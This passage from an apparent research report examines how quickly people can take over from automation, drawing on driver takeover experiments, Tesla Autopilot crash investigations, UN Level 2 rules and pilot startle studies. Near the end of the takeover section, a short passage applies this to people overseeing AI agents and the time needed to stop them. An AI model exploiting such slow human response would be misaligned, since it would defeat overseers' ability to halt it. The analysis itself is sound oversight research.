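Experiments that vary the time budget also suggest that drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time. In earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget and 3.04 seconds with a 7-second one. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues, drivers took 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds, 2.98 when they had 7, 3.47 when they had 11 and 3.08 when they had 15. The longest budget was five times the shortest, but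 drivers took only about 50% longer. Two other experiments in the same review found almost no difference between short and long budgets.

A long takeover time therefore doesn't prove that the driver needed that long. This weakens the claim that people are too slow to be useful, since a driver who takes 3 seconds when given 7 might have managed in 2. But there is a limit to how quickly people can take over safely. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites an experiment in which few drivers got through a hazard safely with 2 seconds' warning, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better.

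### A fast response can be a bad one

In the BMW experiment, drivers who had 5 seconds to take over reacted sooner than those who had 7, but they drove worse. Three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in each group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot.

Gold and colleagues also measured how sharply the car changed speed or direction. Peak acceleration averaged 6.8 metres per second squared in the 5-second group, compared with 2.9 for manual drivers. With 7 seconds, it averaged 5.7 for automated drivers and 1.8 for manual drivers. The researchers concluded that two more seconds could not fully make up for having been disengaged from driving. The groups were small, with 28 automated and 13 manual drivers left after exclusions, and the difference in acceleration between the 5-second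 and 7-second drivers was not statistically significant. The difference between automated and manual drivers was much clearer, even though the manual drivers had no warning tone.

People drive badly in these seconds partly because they don't yet know what is around them. To measure how long it takes to find out, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of a motorway from the driver's viewpoint, lasting 1 to 20 seconds, with four or six other cars in view. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each one was going faster or slower than their own. They stopped getting better at placing the cars once clips lasted between 7 and 12 seconds, but their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

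Those are times for building a complete picture of the traffic, which a driver may not need. A driver can brake for a wreck without knowing the speed of a car two lanes away, although changing lanes safely might require it. The participants were also young, had nothing to put down first and did not drive during the experiment. They had to remember the traffic after the screen went black, while a real driver can look again.

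*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator experiment on spotting hidden hazards. Drivers got 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds of warning and were compared with people who had driven throughout. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot a possible pedestrian hazard as reliably as the comparison group. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimate that a visually distracted driver needs about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness.

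Steering can take longer still to settle. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed data from 37 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and on another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. In both cases drivers took about 10 seconds to start steering actively. They then made exaggerated corrections for another 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. They kept their eyes on the road more steadily when they could predict the switch-off.

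Merat and colleagues averaged the results in five-second blocks, so these times are approximate. The drivers had no obstacle to avoid at that point, and they may have steered little at first because the car was already in the middle of its lane. The experiment suggests that someone who has just taken over would cope less well with a second problem soon afterwards, though it doesn't show that a driver is helpless for 40 seconds.

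The table puts these measurements in order of length. They come from different experiments, so they do not describe one driver's progress.

| What the driver has done | Typical time after the request, switch-off or start of viewing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up from the other task | 0.5 s | Gold and colleagues |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | Gold and colleagues |
| Braked or steered deliberately in an emergency | 2.1 to 3.7 s | Gold and colleagues |
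| Taken control with no time pressure | 4.6 s monitoring, 6.1 s reading (medians) | Eriksson and Stanton |
| Learned where the other cars are | 7 to 12 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Learned how fast the other cars are going | 20 s or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Settled into steady steering | 35 to 40 s | Merat and colleagues |

### Why the average misleads

Takeover times are usually skewed, with most drivers close together and a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. If a carmaker gave drivers only the average takeover time, many of them would have too little time to resume control.

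Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds between drivers. Its two parameters are:

σ² = ln(1 + 1.5² ÷ 3²) ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

μ = ln(3) − σ² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.987

The time within which a given share of drivers has responded is:

*t* = exp(μ + *z*σ)

Here *z* comes from the normal distribution and is 1.645 for 95% of drivers and 2.326 for 99%. At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres every second.

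| | Takeover time | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Median driver | 2.68 s | 97 m |
| Mean | 3.00 s | 108 m |
| 95th percentile | 5.84 s | 211 m |
| 99th percentile | 8.05 s | 291 m |

The slowest 1% of drivers travel at least 291 metres before touching the controls, and would need about 80 metres more to stop under hard braking. If the car allowed 3 seconds to take over, 41% of drivers would be too late. About 2% would be too late with 7 seconds, and about one in 370 with 10 seconds, the usual minimum wait in UN rules for Level 3 cars.

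The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers in medium traffic averaged 3.32 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.44. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher than the median in the 14 experiments that reported both, and the example uses the same ratio.

The slowest drivers may take longer than the published results show. Many experiments have only about 20 participants, so most of them will not include any of the slowest 1% of drivers. The published averages also leave out people who never responded. A poor warning can make the slowest responses much slower. Jarosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which the 95th percentile was 5.6 seconds in one condition and 20.1 seconds in another, because drivers busy with a visual task were late to notice a purely visual request.

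Researchers have warned for years against relying on average takeover times. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report the argument that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) urges designers to consider the range of times as well as the average. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use their pooled averages to decide how much time is safe.

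### How much extra time to allow

The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues covers 100 articles and moves the question from how quickly drivers respond to how much time they should get. The authors propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer has to cover much of what the measured takeover time leaves out, such as completing a lane change, and allow for errors in the prediction. To estimate its size, Liang and colleagues took the time budgets recommended in ten experiments and subtracted the typical takeover time from each. The buffer averaged 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In the combined 8.65 seconds, a car at 130 km/h covers about 312 metres.

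The evidence for the 6-second figure is weak, however. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was the longest or only one the researchers tried, so they could not have found that drivers needed more time. The researchers also based their recommendations on different standards. Some considered only safety, while others considered comfort or efficiency too.

Liang and colleagues argue against a fixed time budget because needs vary between drivers and situations. For example, a car could use a camera to detect that the driver is holding something and warn them earlier. They expect results to improve as the time budget grows and then get slightly worse, since drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. This pattern has some support, but they present it as a hypothesis and call for experiments to measure it.

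Predicting how long a driver will need helps only if the car can identify the problem early enough. It can warn of the end of a motorway minutes ahead, but the range of its sensors limits how early it can warn of a wreck. Prediction errors are also most dangerous with unusual drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep. If the car adapted the warning time to the driver, fewer people would get too little time, but it would still need a way to handle drivers who do not respond.

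### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled used real cars. A simulator can make takeover times look shorter or longer than they would be on the road. Participants know that they are in an experiment and have often practised a takeover, so they expect something to happen. In 92 of the experiments, the same people took part in more than one condition, and drivers are about one second faster in their second takeover than in their first. Someone whose car hasn't asked for help in months is more like a driver facing a takeover for the first time. But nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so participants may hurry less. Zhang and colleagues think that the direction of an effect is more likely to hold on real roads than the exact number of seconds.

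The few road results are broadly similar. Jarosch and colleagues describe tests in which a hidden person drove the car while the participants believed it was driving itself. In non-critical situations, people took 3 to 3.6 seconds on average to resume control. Those who had been searching a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds because they first had to turn round. In another comparison, people reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, while those playing Tetris on a mounted screen took 3.5 seconds.

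Carmakers' own records show faster responses. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average from the pooled experiments. But manufacturers usually employ test drivers to watch the road and intervene. An ordinary owner reading a magazine doesn't have that job or that practice, so these records don't show that people are twice as fast in real cars.

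Of the 520 averages, 486 came from conditions in which a takeover request warned the driver, so the data provide little evidence of how long drivers take to resume control when a system fails on the road without warning.

### How far the seconds carry over to other systems

A takeover time from a car is a poor estimate for most other machines, because the stages differ. An attendant who has to press a large button when a red light comes on has a task closer to the stop sign experiment, where people needed less than a second. The attendant doesn't have to work out what to do or steer anything afterwards. That comparison no longer holds if the attendant has to decide whether the light is a false alarm or walk across the room to reach the button.

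Someone supervising software may need far longer than a driver to resume control. A driver can look up and see a wreck, and most drivers have practised braking for years. The clerk in the payments example needed 40 seconds just to check one payment and press the button. A person overseeing an AI agent might have to read a log of its actions, then work out what it was trying to do and which of several connections to cut. They might also be away from their desk. The driving experiments didn't measure how long any of this takes.

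The patterns are more likely to carry over to other settings than the exact response times, although researchers would have to test them in each setting. People probably respond more slowly to a signal they have never had to act on, and they can miss a silent on-screen message while looking at something else. They may also act before they understand the problem, particularly if the system leaves them very little time. Someone overseeing software could shut down the wrong server, much as a driver might swerve unnecessarily.

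A company that wants to rely on someone to stop its system therefore has to time its own operators on its own controls. It should test them without warning and include those who don't respond in the results. If the company needs the stop to work 99 times in 100, 20 trials are far too few. Even 300 trials without a failure would give it only about 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%.

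## Driver-assistance crashes in which no warning came

In most of the takeover experiments, a signal told drivers when to act. Level 2 drivers can't count on one, because the system may never detect the hazard. They always have the right to take over, using the brake, the steering wheel or a switch, but in many crashes they did so too late or not at all. If they had too little time, they needed an earlier warning or a car that braked by itself. If they had time but weren't looking, they needed a car that was better at keeping their attention. Or they may have seen the hazard and expected the car to deal with it.

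### What the Autopilot investigation found

The best public evidence concerns Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating it in August 2021 because Teslas using Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents.

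NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analysed 16 Autopilot crashes at first-responder scenes, a few of them with road maintenance trucks. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average. A collision warning went off in most of the crashes, but only immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. In the eleven crashes with detailed records, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although every car had registered hands on the wheel. Only two of these eleven drivers had received an alert to pay attention in the last five minutes before impact.

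In January 2018, a Tesla in Culver City, California, sped up and hit a stationary fire truck after the car ahead changed lanes. According to Consumer Reports, Autopilot detected the truck 0.49 seconds before impact. The driver told investigators that he hadn't seen the truck until after the crash.

NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. It set aside 489, mainly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of these 211 crashes.

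| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

An attentive driver could probably have avoided most of the 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds. A car braking hard from 70 mph stops in about the distance it would cover in 2 seconds at that speed. That leaves the driver about 3 seconds to notice a stationary obstacle and start braking, and Level 2 drivers averaged 2.14 seconds in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled. In eight other crashes, the driver had hardly any time to react. The remaining 42 are harder to classify, because a driver with 4 seconds might have stopped, while one with 2 seconds could only have swerved or reduced the speed of the impact.

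NHTSA could establish how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked only in the last second before the crash or not at all, and in 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all.

A lack of time does explain many of the other crashes. In 145 of the 467, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and generally left the lane almost at once. Those drivers needed to switch off the automatic steering earlier, when they were driving in conditions for which Tesla did not recommend using it.

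In another 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it. Turning the wheel hard enough acted as a stop control, but it cancelled only the automatic steering and left the cruise control on, so the car kept going with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied closely, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the driver turned the wheel.

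### The recall and the newer system

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model it had built with Autopilot, about two million cars. The company accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. When the agency closed its Autopilot investigation, it opened a separate query into whether the recall had worked. The crashes it had analysed all happened before the recall, so they cannot show whether it did.

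They also provide little information about Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving. NHTSA counted that system separately and listed 75 crashes involving the test version, one of them fatal. In April 2026 the agency closed an investigation into Actually Smart Summon, a function that brings a parked car to its owner. According to Electrek, the investigation had identified 97 crashes, almost all with minor damage and none with injuries. That result has no bearing on whether a driver at motorway speed would notice that Full Self-Driving had missed something.

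### Mountain View, second by second

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving his Tesla Model X to work on a motorway in Mountain View, California. He had been using Autopilot continuously for nearly 19 minutes. Ahead, an exit lane split off to the left, and a paved triangle called a gore separated it from his lane. A crash attenuator, which absorbs the energy of an impact, stood in front of a concrete barrier at the far end of the gore.

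The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the attenuator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | More than 560 feet | The Tesla follows another car at about 65 mph, with its cruise control set to 75 |
| 5.9 | 560 feet | Autopilot steers left towards the gore; from here on, the car detects no hands on the wheel |
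| 3.9 | 375 feet | The Tesla is fully inside the gore, no longer detects a car ahead and starts to accelerate from 62 mph |
| 0 | 0 | The Tesla hits the attenuator at 71 mph |

The car gave no collision warning and didn't brake. Nor did the driver brake or steer. He died in hospital that afternoon.

The driver had little time to avoid the crash, but probably enough. From 64 mph, the car could have stopped in about 170 feet under hard braking, so he had roughly 4 seconds to start braking after the car began to steer left, or a little over 2 seconds after it was fully inside the gore. He could also have steered back.

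The car's records suggest that he had done that before. On 27 February and 19 March, Autopilot steered left at what appears to have been the same place. The NTSB inferred the location from his usual route because the records had no GPS data. Both times, his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within 2 seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

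So he knew about the fault and could correct it in time when he was paying attention. On the day he died, a strategy game was open on his phone. The phone's logs can't show whether he was holding it, but its data use was consistent with online play. The NTSB concluded that the game had probably distracted him and that he had relied too much on Autopilot.

The car had warned him to put his hands on the wheel, twice with a visual alert and once with a sound, but more than 15 minutes before the crash, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* (2018). Tesla had designed the system so that, at that speed on a divided motorway behind another car, it waited 3 minutes without detecting hands before showing the first alert. It sounded a warning 15 seconds later and another 10 seconds after that, then began to stop the car after 5 more seconds. A car at 65 mph covers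 almost 4 miles in those three and a half minutes.

Two other safeguards failed. The collision warning and automatic braking could recognise vehicles, but Tesla hadn't designed them to detect a crash attenuator. The attenuator was useless because another car had crushed it 11 days earlier, at more than 75 mph. That car's driver survived, and the NTSB thought the Tesla driver would most likely have survived too if the authorities had repaired the attenuator promptly. A working attenuator is a good example of the adaptation that Perez recommends, because it protects people whether or not anyone steers.

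### Drivers who saw the obstacle and waited

Keeping drivers' eyes on the road would not prevent every such crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track supervise a car that steered itself almost perfectly behind another car at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car ahead swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane. The obstacle had been briefly visible from a bend 14 seconds earlier, but the participants had only about 3 seconds to react after the swerve.

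For the first 30 people, the car braked automatically. They had received brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76, the car did not brake. Sixteen received written instructions that stressed their duty to supervise, and 60 were told plainly in training that the car would not detect objects on the road. All of them got reminders if they looked away, and half of the trained group also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Twenty-one of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle. Holding the wheel did not help, as 9 of the 30 people whom the car reminded to hold it crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who had the same training without that reminder.

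In interviews, the drivers who crashed most often said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Some had assumed that the car would brake or steer round the obstacle. Their trust in the car averaged 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 among the 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle in the same 3 seconds. Those who crashed had noticed the obstacle but used up their time deciding whether they or the car should avoid it.

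Victor and colleagues say that the drivers who crashed had their eyes on the obstacle. The evidence is clearest in the group with written instructions, where all five drivers who crashed watched the road throughout the last 5 seconds. In the trained group, about 38% of those who crashed looked away at some point in those seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash, so distraction probably contributed to some of the collisions.

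The test may also exaggerate the problem. The participants knew they were in an experiment, a safety driver was in the car, and some participants pointed out that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The test had no manual-driving group, so it can't show how many manual drivers would have hit the bag. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Level 2 drivers responded to hazards later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Automation had no consistent effect on when drivers first looked at the hazard, which suggests that much of the delay came after they had seen it.

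### A three-second veto under UN rules

Countries that apply UN vehicle rules have a regulation written for Level 2 systems, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024. It leaves the driver responsible at all times but acknowledges that people supervise a system less as it gets better. The car must therefore check that the driver is engaged by monitoring their hands, their eyes or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the car must stop itself.

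The regulation requires much stricter alerts than those in the Mountain View car. ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way* says the system must monitor the driver and sound an alarm if he has not watched the road for 5 seconds. A driver absorbed in a game would probably hear that alarm long before the car left its lane, though at 130 km/h the car would already have travelled 180 metres. But UNECE concedes that monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere, so it would not have identified the people on the Volvo track who watched the obstacle and waited.

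A later version of the regulation, the 01 series of amendments, lets the car start a lane change without the driver's approval. According to Futurium's *Who Is in Control?*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, the car must give at least 3 seconds' notice before it moves sideways, with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. The driver can reject or override the manoeuvre.

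This puts the driver on the loop, with a veto window of at least 3 seconds before the car begins to move over and some further time during the lane change. That should be enough for a driver who has been watching the traffic and already knows that a motorcycle is coming up behind. A driver who has not would first have to find out where the other cars are, which took 7 to 12 seconds in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. The signal also shows only what the car is about to do, not whether it has failed to detect something, so a driver who trusts the system has no particular reason to check.

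Regulators are still extending what these systems may do. In January 2026 a UN working party adopted a draft 02 series of amendments and sent it for a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but feared that longer hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car would bring Level 2 too close to full automation. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group did not answer that request, replying instead that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems.

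A separate proposal, due for a vote in November, would let cars stop prompting drivers to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at speeds up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The Volvo experiment gives this some support because holding the wheel did not prevent collisions, but with only 30 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### The makers' reply

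Tesla told Consumer Reports that its owners had driven billions of miles with Autopilot and that, according to company data, they were safer than people driving without assistance. That safety claim could be true even if an attentive driver would have avoided all 211 of the front-end crashes, because Autopilot may prevent more crashes than it contributes to. NHTSA's investigation does not refute the claim, because the agency based its finding of a defect on how the crashes happened, not on a crash rate.

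Tesla's own figures are weak evidence, however. Most of the crashes the company knows about are reported through the car's mobile connection, generally only when an airbag or similar device has fired. NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record. The comparison could still be valid if Tesla missed the same share of crashes with Autopilot on and off, but nobody has shown that it does.

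Tesla designed the automatic steering for divided highways, which are safer than other roads whoever is driving. Victor and colleagues cite Swedish figures in which cars travel 126 million kilometres per severe or fatal crash on motorways, compared with 39 million on all roads. A system that made no difference to safety could therefore look about three times as safe if people used it only on motorways.

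Manufacturers also reply that they have improved driver monitoring. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla shortened the time before its hands-on alerts. The NTSB considers this the wrong measurement, because force on the steering wheel is a poor indicator of whether the driver is engaged. In 2022, NHTSA had detailed records for 43 Autopilot crashes, and in 37 of them the driver had their hands on the wheel in the last second. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020) notes that some competitors, including General Motors, watch the driver for signs of distraction instead.

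There is good evidence that monitoring changes where people look. On the Volvo track, nobody in the group with written instructions and reminders looked away for more than 8 seconds, while more than a third of those without reminders did. The experiment can't show whether this prevented collisions, because the car braked by itself for drivers who got no reminders.

Tesla's record may not be typical of other manufacturers. NHTSA called the company an outlier for combining a very capable system with weak checks on the driver. In the competing cars NHTSA tested, the assistance resumed after the driver steered briefly. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which makes small corrections more of a nuisance.

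### The interventions nobody counts

These crashes are evidence against the view that a right to stop is enough, since every driver had both the controls and the authority to use them. The regulator's legal power did bring about a change, but the recall came 28 months after the investigation began. On the other hand, the Mountain View driver had successfully used his right to stop at least twice, and neither occasion would have become known if he hadn't later died.

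Critics of the right can cite the 59 crashes with at least 5 seconds of visibility as proof that people supervise badly, but those crashes don't support the stronger claim that people are too slow. The evidence on blame is mixed. Only the operator faced charges in the Tempe case, but NHTSA holds that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect if the manufacturer could have foreseen that misuse. That principle led to a recall at Tesla's expense. The UN regulation also requires manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse, but it keeps the driver responsible for control.

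Automatic braking did not make up for inattention in these crashes, because the car often failed to recognise the hazard the driver had missed. It intervened in about half of the 16 crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes but didn't prevent them. In 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into false alarms, in which Teslas slowed suddenly for no visible reason. NHTSA (2026) reports that incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, and that the danger to drivers appeared low.

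To judge how well people supervise these systems, someone would have to count the successes too:

failure rate = hazards missed ÷ (hazards missed + hazards the driver dealt with)

NHTSA's files contain only the hazards that drivers missed, so they can't show how often drivers miss them. The files would look the same whether drivers dealt with 100 similar hazards for every one they missed, a failure rate of about 1%, or only one, a failure rate of 50%. Cars could provide the count of hazards that drivers dealt with, since they can record when a driver brakes or steers against the automation. Adding a record of where the driver was looking would also distinguish people who never saw the hazard from people who saw it and waited.

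Comparing crash rates before and after the recall would also require counting every crash and matching miles by type of road. Most cars' crash recorders don't store whether the automation was on. The NTSB has asked for a standard set of such data since 2017, and in 2020 it rated the government's response unacceptable.

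## Pilots' final authority under startle and surprise

Airline pilots practise for automation failures throughout their careers, while few car owners ever do. The law also clearly puts pilots in charge of the aircraft. If clear authority and long training can make a right to intervene usable, there should be evidence of it among airline pilots.

### What the rule gives the pilot

Under US federal regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain this in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks (*Responsibility and Authority of the Pilot in Command*, on the flight-training site Angle of Attack).

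The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flights, also gives the pilot in command "final authority". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats ICAO's sentence word for word. ICAO's emergency exception sounds stricter than the American one. According to imibo's *Pilot in command (PIC)*, pilots may depart from the rules only where safety makes this "absolutely necessary". ICAO also holds the pilot in command responsible whether or not that pilot is handling the controls, so the pilot remains responsible when a colleague or an autopilot is flying.

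The aviation rules give one pilot both authority and responsibility, and that pilot doesn't have to ask an airline or a controller for permission. The overseer under Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no comparable duty. Like Article 14, the aviation rules set no response time.

Pilots cannot have an equivalent of the stop button, because an aircraft in flight cannot brake to a halt as a car can. Its only safe state is on the ground, so a pilot who distrusts the automation has to switch it off, fly by hand and eventually land.

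### Two ways to lose time

Startle is the body's reaction to something sudden, loud or threatening. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, describe a reflex that begins within about a tenth of a second. People blink, raise their shoulders and bend their elbows and fingers. If the threat persists, their heart and breathing speed up, and their attention narrows to the threat. In a talk reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, a researcher named Gillen cited findings that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds.

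Surprise is a mismatch between what people expected and what they perceive. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) explains it in terms of "frames", the sets of knowledge and procedures that people use to interpret a situation. A pilot who believes the aircraft is climbing normally may not think of the procedure for a stall, however well he knows it. He first has to give up the old frame and find another, which takes effort and becomes harder under stress. He may also settle on a new frame that is just as wrong.

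Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. Thunder may startle a pilot who has read a storm forecast, while a screen that silently goes blank may surprise but not startle one. Surprise mainly lengthens the time a pilot needs to understand the problem, while startle can disturb any stage of a stop.

### Emergencies outside the training routine

Pilots who handle an emergency perfectly in training can still do badly when it happens in an unfamiliar way. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All eighteen responded correctly to emergencies presented as they are in training, but they often struggled or made critical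 errors when the researchers changed the circumstances.

The emergencies were well-known types. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* lists them as a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, and reports that the pilots also responded more slowly when the event surprised them.

Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills don't train pilots to recognise emergencies. When pilots know which emergency is coming, they practise only the response to it. In a real flight, they must also work out which procedure they need.

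To measure more closely how surprise impairs pilots, Landman and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose even though the aircraft may already be sinking. The pilots averaged nearly 7,000 flying hours. The researchers briefed them on the recommended recovery and had them practise on eight upsets, four of them stalls.

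In one test, the pilots knew they would stall as they crossed a landmark. In the other, they thought the stall exercises were over and they were now judging illusions of movement. Just before the stall, the researchers asked them to rate their nausea on a scale beside the throttle levers, which took their eyes off the instruments. Half of the pilots did the surprise test first.

| | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
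|---|---|---|
| Average time to first control input | 2.02 s | 4.12 s |
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gave priority to lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Held the nose down as the warnings required | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim (a control that holds the nose in position) to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average height lost | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |

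Nobody followed the procedure better when surprised, and five pilots completed three fewer of its four steps.

Some of these differences were less serious than they look. A pilot who lowered the nose still failed that step if he made a strong correction to roll or direction at about the same time. At least one pilot failed this way after pushing the nose down as far as it would go. All 20 pilots recovered without a dramatic loss of height. The average response time doubled, but the pilots lost only about 12% more height.

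Looking away, not just surprise, contributed to the extra 2.1 seconds. Many of the pilots also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues accept that the practice was too short to make the pilots fully proficient, and that full proficiency might protect against surprise. Casner's experiment gives some reason to doubt that protection, because the pilots in it had completely mastered the trained version.

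Other experiments had similar results. In one scenario in *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure, despite a briefing on it. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study in which no pilot crashed after an expected engine failure but only 54.5% landed safely after an unexpected one. When the failure was unexpected, the pilots looked outside more and at their instruments less. Those who landed safely had spent more time looking at the airspeed, attitude and height displays than those who crashed, although this doesn't prove that looking there saved them.

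### How much of the delay is reflex

The newest experiment suggests that the startle reflex itself takes little time. Chen and colleagues had 26 professional pilots fly eight short flights in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. In three of the flights, the pilots had to correct for a failed engine, a jammed flap or cargo that broke loose and slid towards the tail. The other flights included one with a lightning strike, one with a blank display and two without incident. While flying, the pilots listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once if the number was odd and twice if it was even. Slower answers meant that they had less attention to spare.

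The pilots answered 49 milliseconds later for each extra point of startle they reported on a five-point scale, so moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about a fifth of a second. The engine failure added 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for startle and surprise. Having to control the aircraft therefore took more of the pilots' attention than being startled did.

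The lightning strike and the blank display slowed the pilots only briefly, which suggests Gillen's 30 seconds is an upper limit rather than the usual case. But the pilots knew they were in no danger, and a real emergency might startle them far more.

Surprise had no separate effect on the answers. This may not conflict with the stall experiment, because Chen and colleagues timed a simple side task, while Landman and colleagues timed the first response to the emergency. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their events were too easy to understand to require much reframing. Pilots with more flying hours generally slowed down less.

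In one flight, a bird strike set off a continuous false stall alarm. The pilots didn't need to correct anything, but the alarm seemed to disrupt them about as much as the failures they had to correct by hand.

### What Boeing and the FAA assumed about pilots

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to deal with several alarms at once while software called MCAS, acting on false data, pushed their noses down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘A Gap’*.

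Boeing had assessed in advance what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. In such an assessment, engineers can treat a fault as manageable if they assume that pilots will recognise and correct it in time. Without that assumption, they have to allow for the same fault destroying the aircraft and add stronger safeguards. The assumption therefore affects how much protection the manufacturer builds in, much as Uber's reliance on its operator shaped the braking software in Tempe.

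The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines the assumptions Boeing and the FAA made about how pilots would respond. In announcing the report, the NTSB said the crews' responses had not matched those assumptions. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear directions on how to account for several simultaneous alerts. A manufacturer could therefore consider how pilots would respond to a fault without considering the noise and conflicting information that would accompany it.

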